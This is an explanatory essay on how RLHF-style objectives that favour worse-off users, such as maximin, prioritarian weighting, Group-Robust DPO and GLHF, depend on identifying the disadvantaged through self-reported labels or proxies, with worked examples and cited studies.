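# Identifying worse-off users when an AI objective prioritizes them

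## Why favouring the worse-off requires knowing who they are

Training an AI system means adjusting it until it scores well on an objective, a quantity its developer has chosen. When many people with different tastes use one system, the objective has to combine what is good for each of them into a single score, usually by adding or averaging. Some researchers have proposed objectives that favour the worse-off instead. These either give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off or count only the result for the worst-off group, as the MaxMin-RLHF method does. To use either kind, a developer has to know who is worse off, which ordinary training data doesn't record.

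### What pooled feedback leaves out

Most of these proposals modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a chatbot to what people want. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a rater would like a given answer. The predicted chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is usually σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so equal scores give even odds and a large gap makes the higher-scoring answer nearly certain to be picked. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

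The comparisons are normally pooled without regard to who made which. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of a fixed list of features and that the training questions match those the model gets in use. Under these assumptions, it shows that the trained model gives each person the same average utility as a lottery that answers every question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. Only the share of raters who chose each answer affects the result, so a destitute rater's choice has the same effect as a rich rater's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model still follows an implicit rule for combining preferences, but the preferences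 it serves aren't society's.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a serious defence of adding up users' utilities, based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each user's choices among gambles fit the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's choices fit them too and treat users alike, and that society is indifferent whenever every user is. Under these assumptions, the only way to combine the users is to sum their utilities. People who want to favour the worse-off can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes how they can keep expected utility theory but drop the assumption that a gamble is worth its expected wellbeing to the person who faces it. The utilities that society sums may then already count a gain in wellbeing for less when the person is better off.

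### Three rules and what a developer needs for each

If w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the wellbeing levels of n people under some version of a model, the utilitarian sum ranks versions by w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. A developer using it to compare two versions needs to know only the gains and losses between them, not how well off anyone was beforehand.

Prioritarian weighting ranks versions by g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so a benefit always counts, but it counts for less the better off its recipient already is. The philosopher Derek Parfit states the idea in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He takes a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can move to a city, where a disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy sibling would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy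 child and the disabled child at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. A parent who gives enough priority to the worse-off child picks the city, but Parfit leaves open how much is enough. With the square root as g, the suburb still wins, by 8.0 to 7.6. Choosing g is a moral decision that cannot be settled by data about users.

To apply this rule, the developer needs to know how much each person would gain and how well off each person is. Ranking users from worst to best off isn't enough, because the rule depends on absolute levels. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and they would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them.

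Maximin ranks versions by the lowest w alone. It is a simple form of the difference principle, which the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) used in *A Theory of Justice* to judge the basic institutions of a society. Rawls saw that it requires less measurement, because once we have found the worst-off person, we only have to ask which option is better for that person, not how far below the others she is. The result therefore depends on finding the right person. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this, though it is aimed at leximin, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-lowest person. Darsh and a group of other people have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches. A pill can either keep his headaches from growing slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness, and leximin requires giving it to Darsh. The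 encyclopedia offers this as a reason to think the rule too extreme. The case also suggests that applying the rule can depend on measuring very small differences between people, since only the headaches make Darsh worse off than the rest.

All three rules assume that wellbeing can be compared between people. Otherwise, "Ana is worse off than Ben" and "Ben gains more than Ana" would be meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the sum requires comparable gains, maximin requires comparable levels, and prioritarian weighting requires both, plus a meaningful zero point.

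### A swapped record

Suppose Ana is at wellbeing 1 and Ben is at 9, and the developer can ship either an update that raises Ana by 1 or one that raises Ben by 2. Ben's update gives the larger sum. If g is the square root, Ana's gain counts as √2 − √1 ≈ 0.41 and Ben's as √11 − √9 ≈ 0.32, so Ana's update ranks higher. It also ranks higher under maximin, because only Ana's update raises the lower of the two wellbeing levels.

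Now suppose the developer knows what each update would add for each account but may have swapped the two wellbeing records, so the account marked "Ana" might belong to the person whose wellbeing is 9. The weighted gains are as follows.

| Update | Records right | Records swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more for the account marked "Ana" | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 2 more for the account marked "Ben" | 0.32 | 0.73 |

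If p is the chance of a swap, the first update has an expected value of 0.41(1 − p) + 0.16p and the second 0.32(1 − p) + 0.73p. The two are equal when p is about 15%. Above that, a developer who wants to favour the worse-off should ship the update for the account marked "Ben". They would choose the same update by maximizing the sum, which requires no wellbeing records.

The 15% threshold depends on this set-up. If g is a logarithm, which curves more sharply than a square root, the threshold rises to about a third. If the developer instead calculates the expected wellbeing behind each account before applying g, the threshold falls to about 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine a ranking of gambles, so the developer also has to choose when to apply g.

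Even correct records of who is lower, and by how much, are not enough, because whose gain takes priority also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If we add 10 to both people's levels, Ana stands at 11 and Ben at 19. The distance between them and the gains on offer stay the same, but Ana's gain now counts for 0.15 and Ben's for 0.22, so Ben comes first. A wellbeing survey with a scale from 0 to 10 has a zero, but it may not be the right one.

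If the records are swapped, maximin gives all the priority to the wrong person. The person at 9 rises to 10, and the person at 1 gets nothing, although the second update would have raised her to 3. Square-root weighting still gives some weight to a mislabelled person's gains. Had the second update been worth 5 units, square-root weighting would have chosen it even on the wrong records, by 0.74 to 0.41, while maximin would still have rejected it. In the original example, a developer could hedge by comparing the expected level of the lowest person under each update, and would then keep favouring the account marked "Ana" until the chance of a swap reached one in three. But hedging requires an estimate of the error rate, and a plain worst-group objective has no term for one.

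### Three meanings of "worse off"

So far w has just meant "wellbeing". Writing about AI and fairness uses "worst off" for at least three things: having low wellbeing in life, belonging to a disadvantaged group, and getting the least from the model. A method that finds people who are worst off in one sense can easily miss those who are worst off in another.

Parfit and Rawls had in mind people with low wellbeing in life, but that leaves open whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, to people who are worse off at the time, or to the most urgent needs. Parfit raises this question by imagining a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. He then drops the view that urgent needs come first, and stipulates that in his examples the people worse off now are also worse off over their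 lives. A chatbot developer can't stipulate that, because a prosperous user asking about chest pain may well be worse off at that moment than a poor user asking for a recipe. Parfit also has his readers imagine that they know how well off everybody would be. That is a fair assumption in moral philosophy, but finding this out is the developer's whole difficulty.

Rawls tried to say how to identify the worst-off. He measures people's positions by primary goods, the things everyone is supposed to want whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He chose this measure partly for a practical reason, which is that people can publicly agree on who has more income but not on who is happier. He still calls defining the least fortunate group the serious difficulty. He suggests including either everyone with roughly the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less,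 or everyone with less than half the median. These cut-offs may pick out different people, and Rawls concedes "a certain arbitrariness" in any such line. He also assumes that everyone's health is within the normal range, so his measure ignores the pain of a rich person who suffers constantly. Parfit would count that pain, since he lists worse health and shorter lives among the ways of being worse off. Rawls also meant his principle for a society's basic structure, so applying it to a single product needs a separate argument.

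Membership of a disadvantaged group is easier to observe than wellbeing. Rawls lets sex, race and culture define relevant positions where a society assigns unequal basic rights on those grounds. For an AI developer, though, group membership usually stands in for a level of wellbeing that nobody has measured, and wellbeing varies within a group. A wealthy member of a poor group therefore gets priority over a poor member of a wealthy group. The effect on these two people is much the same as if their records had been swapped, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

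"Worse-off" can also mean served worst by the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues use "worst-off agent" for the person who gets the least utility from the model's choices, relative to picking between two answers at random. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between chatbot responses. Under pooled RLHF, and even under the exact utilitarian optimum, some of these people did worse than they would have with random picks. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everybody removed this harm but lowered the average somewhat. Mathematically, the minimum acts as extra weight on exactly those people who would otherwise fall below it, and the calculation identifies them from their choices alone. This is attractive because it requires no data on income or ethnicity, but it also means that a billionaire with unusual tastes would count as worse-off.

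*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of concave functions, as prioritarian weighting does, but applies it to how accurately the training labels represent each person's preferences. An AI simulator guesses most people's preferences, and the developer can collect real human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons. A person counts as disadvantaged when the training labels represent her preferences inaccurately, and the method directs human labels towards such people until their position improves. Separately, the developer may give a fixed extra weight to a chosen group, which need not be disadvantaged. The paper's example is students who like a tutor to question them in the Socratic manner, and in the main experiments the group is a random tenth of the simulated people. The paper notes that the two priorities "need not align", and one of its theorems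 shows that priority for the people represented worst can override priority for the chosen group. If the function is concave enough, and a single allocation is best for the person with the lowest score, that allocation is selected however much weight the chosen group carries.

Researchers have proposed several ways to find the people an objective is meant to favour. A developer can ask people which groups they belong to, or predict disadvantage from other data, such as a postcode or writing style. A third option is to look for clusters of like-minded people in the preference data, without using group labels. A fourth is to avoid sorting people at all. The best choice depends on whether the users a model serves worst are also the people worst off in life, whether the raters include worse-off people, and how much a developer may learn about anyone under privacy rules.

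## The case for asking people which groups they belong to

The most direct way to find out who belongs to a disadvantaged group is to ask. A developer can ask every rater a few questions about age, ethnicity, disability or income, store the answers as group labels alongside that person's comparisons, and ask users the same questions when they open an account.

People know things about themselves that an observer can't see, such as their religion, their sexual orientation or a chronic illness. The sociologist Luiz Augusto Campos, speaking to The Brazilian Report about university quotas, describes self-declaration as the stage at which a person understands that they may face discrimination for not being white. Guessing someone's group wrongly can also be worse than not knowing it. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), a language model predicted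 where people would go next. Its top guess was right 19.8% of the time without demographic details, 20.4% with the correct ones and 15.0% with somebody else's. The correct details made no detectable difference, so the experiment mainly supports avoiding wrong labels.

Labels with ordinary names also let people challenge the developer's choices. If the list has age bands but nothing on disability, an organisation of disabled users can see the gap and complain.

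Labels also let people check the results. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose training a second model without the labels and comparing the two models' errors group by group, which is possible only if the labels were recorded. When they tried this on a model that screens patients for sleep apnea, they found that adding sex and age group cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

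### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts group labels into the training objective. Its method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on raters' choices. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, the loss on that comparison is −log σ(βh), where h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of A over B, β is a positive constant, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in RLHF. The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and falls towards zero as the chatbot comes to favour A.

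DPO averages this loss over all comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues average it separately for each group and minimize the largest of those averages. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random and look up the rater's group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the chatbot to reduce the loss on that comparison, with a bigger adjustment if the group's weight is high.

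The method draws small groups less often, so it scales up their effect in proportion. Over time, the groups with the highest accumulated loss gain weight. The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the chatbot must be given a person's group in use as well as in training. Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for a different training method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, so the survey *RLHF* (2025) calls the method here Group-Robust DPO.

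Looking only at the worst group can lower the average, so Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise with a parameter χ between 0 and 1:

(1 − χ) × average loss across groups + χ × largest group loss

If two groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.3 and χ is one half, the first group's loss gets three quarters of the weight and the second group's gets one quarter. At χ = 1, the second group's loss would get no weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to set χ, which is a moral choice like the choice of g in prioritarian weighting. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses an exponent p in place of χ to combine several rewards, which may belong to different groups. With p = 1 the result is the weighted average, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest reward matters. With equal weights, p = ½ gives the same ranking as the square-root weighting of Ana's and Ben's gains.

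Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on a small language model, Gemma-2B, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country as a group, its most popular answer to a question as the preferred one, and another answer picked at random as the rejected one. Compared with the same training without group weights, a variant of the method with a squared loss lowered the loss of the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. The weights rose on groups 2 and 5, which would be Egypt and Japan if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan is rich and supplied the most data, so a high loss does not reliably indicate poverty. Ramesh and colleagues say that the method has no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

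A high loss may not mean that a group could be served better. If a group's members split evenly on every question, no model can get its loss below 0.69. Suppose the members of a second group agree nine times out of ten, and its loss is 0.6 but could fall to about 0.33. The worst-group objective depends only on the loss of the evenly split group, which is already as low as it can go, and gives no weight to reducing the second group's loss.

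### Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes a similar objection to worst-group losses. Its own method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), compares each group's result with the best result that group could have had.

They measure the shortfall by distortion. A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each answer the model might give. A group's distortion is the highest average utility its members could get if they all received the same lottery, divided by the average utility they actually get from the model. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as under its best lottery, and 1.25 means it gets four fifths as much. The figure can fall below 1, because the model may give different members different answers. In theoretical work, "distortion" usually means the worst value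 this ratio can take across all the utilities people might have.

The developer names the groups in advance. They may overlap, and one group can contain everybody. Overlap makes the problem hard because a person may belong to five groups but receives only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of K groups would mean up to 2^K models, each with a small fraction of the data. GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives in training, it blends the lotteries of all her groups, then draws one answer from the blend and another at random from the remaining answers. She chooses between the two. She makes only this one comparison, which updates the lottery and weight of every group she is in. After training, a new user gets the average of the blends saved for people with the same memberships. The developer therefore has to know people's groups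 both in training and in use.

With enough users, GLHF guarantees every named group a distortion of at most (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1), where β measures how reliably people pick the answer with the higher utility, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. This limit is about 1.31 at β = 2 and 2.07 at β = 4. It rises as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower limit for every possible set of preferences. However, the limit approaches 1 if nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give.

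If a group makes up a share p of T users, the bound's main error term shrinks like 1/√(Tp), so a group with 1% of the users needs about ten times as many users overall as one with 10%. The bound is also loose. It limits the margin by which any single lottery could beat the model's answers in head-to-head choices by the group's members, measured as the share of wins minus the share of losses. This margin can't exceed 1, but the formula gives a limit above 2 with four answers, six groups, 95% confidence and about 435 members in training, which matches one group in the paper's coffee study. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 members. For groups of ordinary size, the case for GLHF therefore depends on the experiments.

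The main experiment uses ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Brodkey and colleagues turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person for training and measured welfare on held-out people's ratings. They evaluated six overlapping groups: everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The mean distortion of the worst-served group was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, a method that gives everybody the same lottery. GLHF also did slightly better for the whole population, at 0.992 against 1.005.

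Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, better than Nash learning and not far behind GLHF. Much of the gap between 1.28 and 1.08 therefore comes from the harm that majority-pleasing training did to people with other tastes. The study also had no group defined by income, health or any other measure of disadvantage. In a second experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, on answers to why the sky is blue, the figures were 1.07 and 1.36, but a language model playing personas supplied the ratings. Both results depend on giving the lowest rating a utility of zero, which also mattered for Ana and Ben.

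GLHF differs from maximin because it measures what each group gets against the best that group could get. Suppose the best lottery for one group gives its members 0.3 on average and they get 0.3, while another group could get 0.9 and gets 0.75. The distortions are 1 and 1.2, so by this measure only the second group has a complaint. Maximin would give priority to the first group because its members get less. A developer who wants to favour the worse-off would have to add a rule for choosing between groups. But such a rule matters only when groups compete, and a model that can give different people different answers avoids much of the competition.

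### Who writes the list

Both methods can protect only the groups that somebody has named. Brodkey and colleagues chose their coffee groups by judgment, after looking at a reserved sample of 375 people. They picked three groups whose tastes went against the average and two whose tastes agreed with it. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a company could use the same freedom to pick groups it already serves well. A group left off the list is covered only by the guarantee for the whole population, which can hold even when that group does badly.

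Defenders can reply that adding groups requires little extra data. The error in GLHF grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so at the scale of the coffee study, going from 6 groups to 600 would roughly double the number of members each group needs. A developer could therefore accept nearly every group anyone proposes. I think this largely answers the worry about a long list, though people with the least time and the weakest organisations may never propose a group. Some critics also hold that the categories themselves do harm.

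Combinations of traits are harder to handle, because ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations and many will contain few raters or none. Yet the harm may show up only in a combination. The sleep apnea model had one adjustment for sex and one for age, so it couldn't account for age mattering differently for men and women. GLHF can likewise satisfy its guarantees for women and for people over 45 while serving women over 45 badly. The developer can add that combination to the list, but it is smaller than either group, so its error will be larger. The work of Suriyakumar and colleagues suggests a more modest remedy. The developer can test the combinations that are large enough and, where the labels make things worse, go back to the model without them.

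### People who decline to answer

Some people won't say which groups they belong to. In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues kept these people in the group that includes everyone but left them out of any group defined by a question they didn't answer. A woman who declines every question therefore gets answers fitted to the whole population, which will suit her less well the more unusual her tastes are.

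Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, show how to make it safer for people to decline to share their group membership. Their systems tell people how much more accurate a prediction would become if they answered a question, and drop questions that bring no gain. People who decline get predictions that are, on average for their group, at least as accurate as those of a generic model trained without group labels. Guessing a missing answer doesn't guarantee this, even when the guess is right. In one of their constructed examples, the generic model is correct for all 24 older women and the model with labels is wrong for all 24, so a system that correctly guessed an older woman's undisclosed age and sex would give her a wrong prediction.

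A safe default still doesn't identify the worse-off among people who decline to answer, and shame gives some of them a reason to decline. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026), in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, found that welfare recipients are more likely to conceal their benefits in surveys when fewer people in their local network receive them, and argue that stigma is the cause. But people who don't disclose aren't always served worse. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), models predicted moral judgments slightly better for people whose age or gender was unknown than for people who had disclosed it.

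A developer can also ask only raters, not users, which groups they belong to. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which extends MaxMin-RLHF, assumes that the developer knows every rater's group. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses group information only in training, because developers usually don't know users' groups once the model is deployed. It trains a specialist reward model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgments. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 57% under standard training to 75% for minority groups, and from 88% to 91% for the majority. Just giving minority data more weight raised accuracy to 73% and 90%. The groups in *PAFO* are people with common or rare preferences, so the results don't show that the approach would work for groups defined by ethnicity or income. The trained model also has to rely on each user's past choices instead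 of what users say about themselves.

### People who give a false answer

Whether people gain by lying about their group depends on how the system uses the label. If the label only selects the answers a person receives, someone who claims the wrong group gets answers meant for other people. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that people do best by telling the truth if every group gets predictions at least as good under its own label as under any other label or none. GLHF nearly meets this condition. Its guarantee covers every permitted lottery, including those that other groups receive. With enough data, a group's members therefore can't gain much on average by claiming to belong to another group, though individual members with unusual tastes might.

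Once disadvantaged groups get more weight, people have a reason to misreport which group they belong to. Suppose a developer uses the weights of Ramesh and colleagues to train a model that gives everyone the same answers, and one group supplies 5% of the comparisons but holds half the weight. Each of its comparisons then counts 19 times as much as one from outside the group. A rater who wants more influence over the model can get it by saying she belongs to the group. Formal work on worst-group fairness often leaves this out. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024), for example, lets people manipulate their other details but assumes that they can't change their group. *For One and All* (2023), which deals with dividing up goods, considers false membership and gives a condition under which nobody gains much from it.

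Anti-poverty programmes have dealt with this incentive for decades. Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, studied a programme in which applicants listed their possessions and officials then visited their homes. A Wilson Center summary of a talk on the research identifies the programme as Mexico's Oportunidades. Among recipients who owned a car, 83% had said they didn't, according to figures the economist Chris Blattman quotes from the study. The rate among all applicants may be lower, since admitting to a car presumably made people less likely to receive the benefit. But 39% of those without a toilet claimed to have one, which Martinelli and Parker attribute to embarrassment. They also found that larger benefits led people to hide more goods and falsely claim fewer. A worst-group objective therefore has to deal with both better-off people who claim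 to be poor and very poor people who deny it.

The public needs to see the groups and weights in order to dispute them, but this openness can make cheating easier because it also shows people which answers would get them priority. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied Colombia, where a poverty score decided who could get benefits. After local officials learned the formula, there was a sharp jump in the number of households right at the cut-off.

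The evidence on ethnicity is less alarming. In *Incentives to Identify*, Antman and Duncan (2019) find that after a state banned affirmative action, children of mixed Black ancestry became 2% to 4% more likely to be identified as Black, and people of mixed Asian ancestry became 12% to 21% more likely to be identified as Asian. Francisca Antman and Brian Duncan had earlier reported that Americans of mixed Black and other ancestry became about 30% less likely to identify as Black after a ban, which suggested that some had claimed the identity for its benefits. They traced that result to a coding error and corrected it using extended data. How people identify does respond to policy, most of all among those with distant ties to a group, but about 99% of people with only African ancestry identify as Black. The error is also a warning, because it affected only 0.55% of the sample, yet about half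 of the people originally classed as having mixed Black ancestry didn't belong in that group, which was enough to reverse the finding for it.

The usual remedy for false answers is to check them, and Brazil has tried this with race. All its federal universities have had to reserve places by income and race since 2012 (Zeidan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023, *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions*). Universities began by taking applicants' word for their race, and many later set up panels to verify it. *Racial Heteroidentification Committees for Admission to Federal Universities* reports that admissions of self-declared Black applicants fell significantly at one university after a panel began work. The panel may have caught impostors, turned away people with a genuine claim, or discouraged them from applying, and we can't tell which from the fall alone.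 Moraes Silva, Toste Daflon and Giraut, in *Seeing Race Like a State*, argue that such panels change how people understand race, because the panels have to decide what race is and who can see it. Verification therefore weakens the first argument for asking, that people are the best authority on their own identity. To verify answers, a chatbot company would also have to collect far more evidence about its users than a ticked box, which the law may not allow.

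### Badly-off people in well-off groups

Even when a label is true, people within the group differ. Suppose wellbeing averages 4 in one group and 6 in another, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 2 in each. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the better-off group will be worse off about 24% of the time. In most of these pairs, the two people's wellbeing will be fairly close, so the typical mistake does less harm than swapping Ana's record with Ben's. But the mistake is serious for anyone in the better-off group who is very badly off.

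Guarantees based on group averages can also leave some people unprotected. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, there are three equally common kinds of people, who all want the same answer. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A model that gives the right answer only to the second kind gives both groups half of their best possible welfare, although two thirds of the people get nothing. Similarly, in their country experiment, Ramesh and colleagues treated each country's most popular answer as its preference, so Nigerians who gave other answers had no influence on what counted as serving Nigeria well.

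Defenders of labels can answer that a developer could also ask about debt, hunger or illness, just as Brazil's quotas use income as well as race. A poor member of a rich group could then get priority because of her own circumstances. This is the best reply to the objection, and I think anyone who wants to find the worst-off by asking should ask about circumstances first. But shame is likely to interfere most with these answers. Martinelli and Parker found that lacking something is more embarrassing when more households own it, and Celhay and colleagues found that people are more likely to hide that they receive welfare where fewer of their neighbours receive it. Group labels miss poor people who live among better-off people, and these people may also be the least willing to say that they are poor.

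## The case for predicting disadvantage from other data

Prediction can identify poor people who would never tell a company that they are poor. The developer infers disadvantage from data already on file, such as a name, a postcode, a benefits record or a year of conversations. Each can serve as a proxy, an observed feature that stands in for an unrecorded trait.

The practical argument for proxies is that developers usually don't have group labels. LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race or ethnicity, but only about 6% have done so, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Those members chose to answer, so they may differ from the rest. The company tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but had trouble estimating its size. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic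 Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, point out that US lenders are not allowed to collect race for credit cards or car loans. A developer in that position who refuses to use proxies won't learn which groups the model works badly for.

Prediction can also target need directly rather than group membership. Governments do this with means tests based on household traits when officials can't observe income. They survey a sample of households in detail and estimate how well visible traits, such as the roof, the toilet and the number of rooms, predict spending. They then score every applicant on those traits alone. The Colombian poverty score that Camacho and Conover studied was a test of this kind. A chatbot developer could similarly try to predict need from signs of debt, illness or unemployment in people's conversations.

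### Surnames and addresses

The best-known proxy for ethnicity in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. Census tables give the share of people with each surname who belong to each ethnic group, and the share of each group's members who live in each area. For each group, the method multiplies these two numbers, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and one of them lives in an area where 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans live. The products are in the ratio 2.4 to 0.4, so the address raises the chance that the person is Black from 60% to 86%.

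The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. LinkedIn uses it to check whether its ranking systems treat ethnic groups equally. The company counts each member towards every group's average in proportion to the estimated probability that they belong to that group, rather than assigning them to one, and deletes the individual estimates afterwards.

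BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each ethnic group, which is probably false. *STRATA* (2025) puts its error rate on Florida voters at 15.1%, and the errors are uneven. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and more than 65% in its richest, where it tends to classify them as white. This pattern should worry a regulator measuring discrimination more than a developer who wants to help the badly off, because the method most often misses those in rich areas. But missing about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas, where need is greatest, is still a serious failure.

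Newer methods reduce the problem. In the same North Carolina test, a language model's errors for Black voters didn't rise with the area's income, though its errors for Hispanic voters did. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) traces much of the pattern to surnames missing from the census table, for which standard BISG uses a generic guess. Replacing that guess with one based on the name itself made accuracy depend much less on local income.

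### What conversations reveal

A chatbot company has much more information about its users than their surnames. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with survey answers about who they were. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, and roughly one in fifty was mainly about the user's money. The researchers removed messages in which users described their own demographics and asked a language model to infer the users' traits from the rest.

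The study measured success with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the model finds everyone in a category and puts nobody there by mistake. Averaged over the categories, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. For 212 Indian users, it also scored 0.78 for education and 0.56 for income, which was divided into four bands. Google searches gave a slightly better score for income, 0.62. These figures probably understate what a company could do, because it would have the unfiltered messages and could use a stronger model than the one in the study, which dates from 2024.

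The errors matter more here than the averages. The model misclassified nearly half of the women as men, often because they asked about programming or finance, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It made similar errors about income. In the search histories, well-off people mostly looked up ordinary things, so the model tended to put them in a middle income band. Students and people on low incomes who researched professional certificates or expensive goods looked richer than they were. A developer who relied on such guesses could therefore easily miss poor people with ambitions, and would give priority to those who fit the model's expectations of poor people.

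Accuracy is higher when people state the facts outright. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 80.4% of the demographic and socioeconomic details it extracted from 240 synthetic conversations. But that figure covers only the details the model guessed at, and across all kinds of detail, it guessed at 43% of the possible total. A developer also needs to know whether a model refrains from guessing when it has no evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) tests this by asking models to infer traits, including high or low socioeconomic status, from questions that contain no evidence about them, and counting any guess as a failure. Even an accurate system would face privacy objections, since users never agreed to such inferences.

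### The arithmetic of wrong flags

Suppose 10% of users belong to a disadvantaged group, and a proxy correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The results for 1,000 users are as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the group | 80 | 20 |
| Not in the group | 90 | 810 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged people, or 47%, belong to the group. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a group is small. The proxy classifies 89% of users correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would classify 90% correctly.

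The errors also make the group look better off than it is. If its members have an average wellbeing of 4, everyone else averages 6, and the errors are unrelated to wellbeing, the flagged people average 5.06 and the others 5.95. A true gap of 2 appears as 0.89, about 45% of its size. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives a similar result for ethnicity. If names are unrelated to outcomes once ethnicity and area are known, sorting people into their most likely group shrinks the measured gap in each area in proportion to the rate of misclassification. A developer who knows the error rates can undo this kind of shrinkage, in the wellbeing example by dividing the measured gap by 0.45.

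Without that correction, a worst-group objective can prioritize the wrong group. Suppose the model's loss is 0.9 for the group's members and 0.5 for the other 900 people. The flagged people then have an average loss of 0.69. If a different, correctly labeled group has a loss of 0.75, the objective will prioritize that group, even though the first group's members do worse. Even when the objective prioritizes the flagged people, 53% of them are not in the group, and the 20 members the proxy missed get no weight.

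Milder weighting does less damage. If each flagged person counts three times as much as each unflagged person, the group receives 19% of the total weight, compared with 25% with perfect labels and 10% with no weighting.

### When the errors are related to outcomes

The correction works only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to people's outcomes. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an example where they are related. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who doesn't know anyone's group assigns each person to the majority group of their neighbourhood and finds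 a gap of 100 points. Within the disadvantaged group, this proxy misclassifies exactly the people who were approved.

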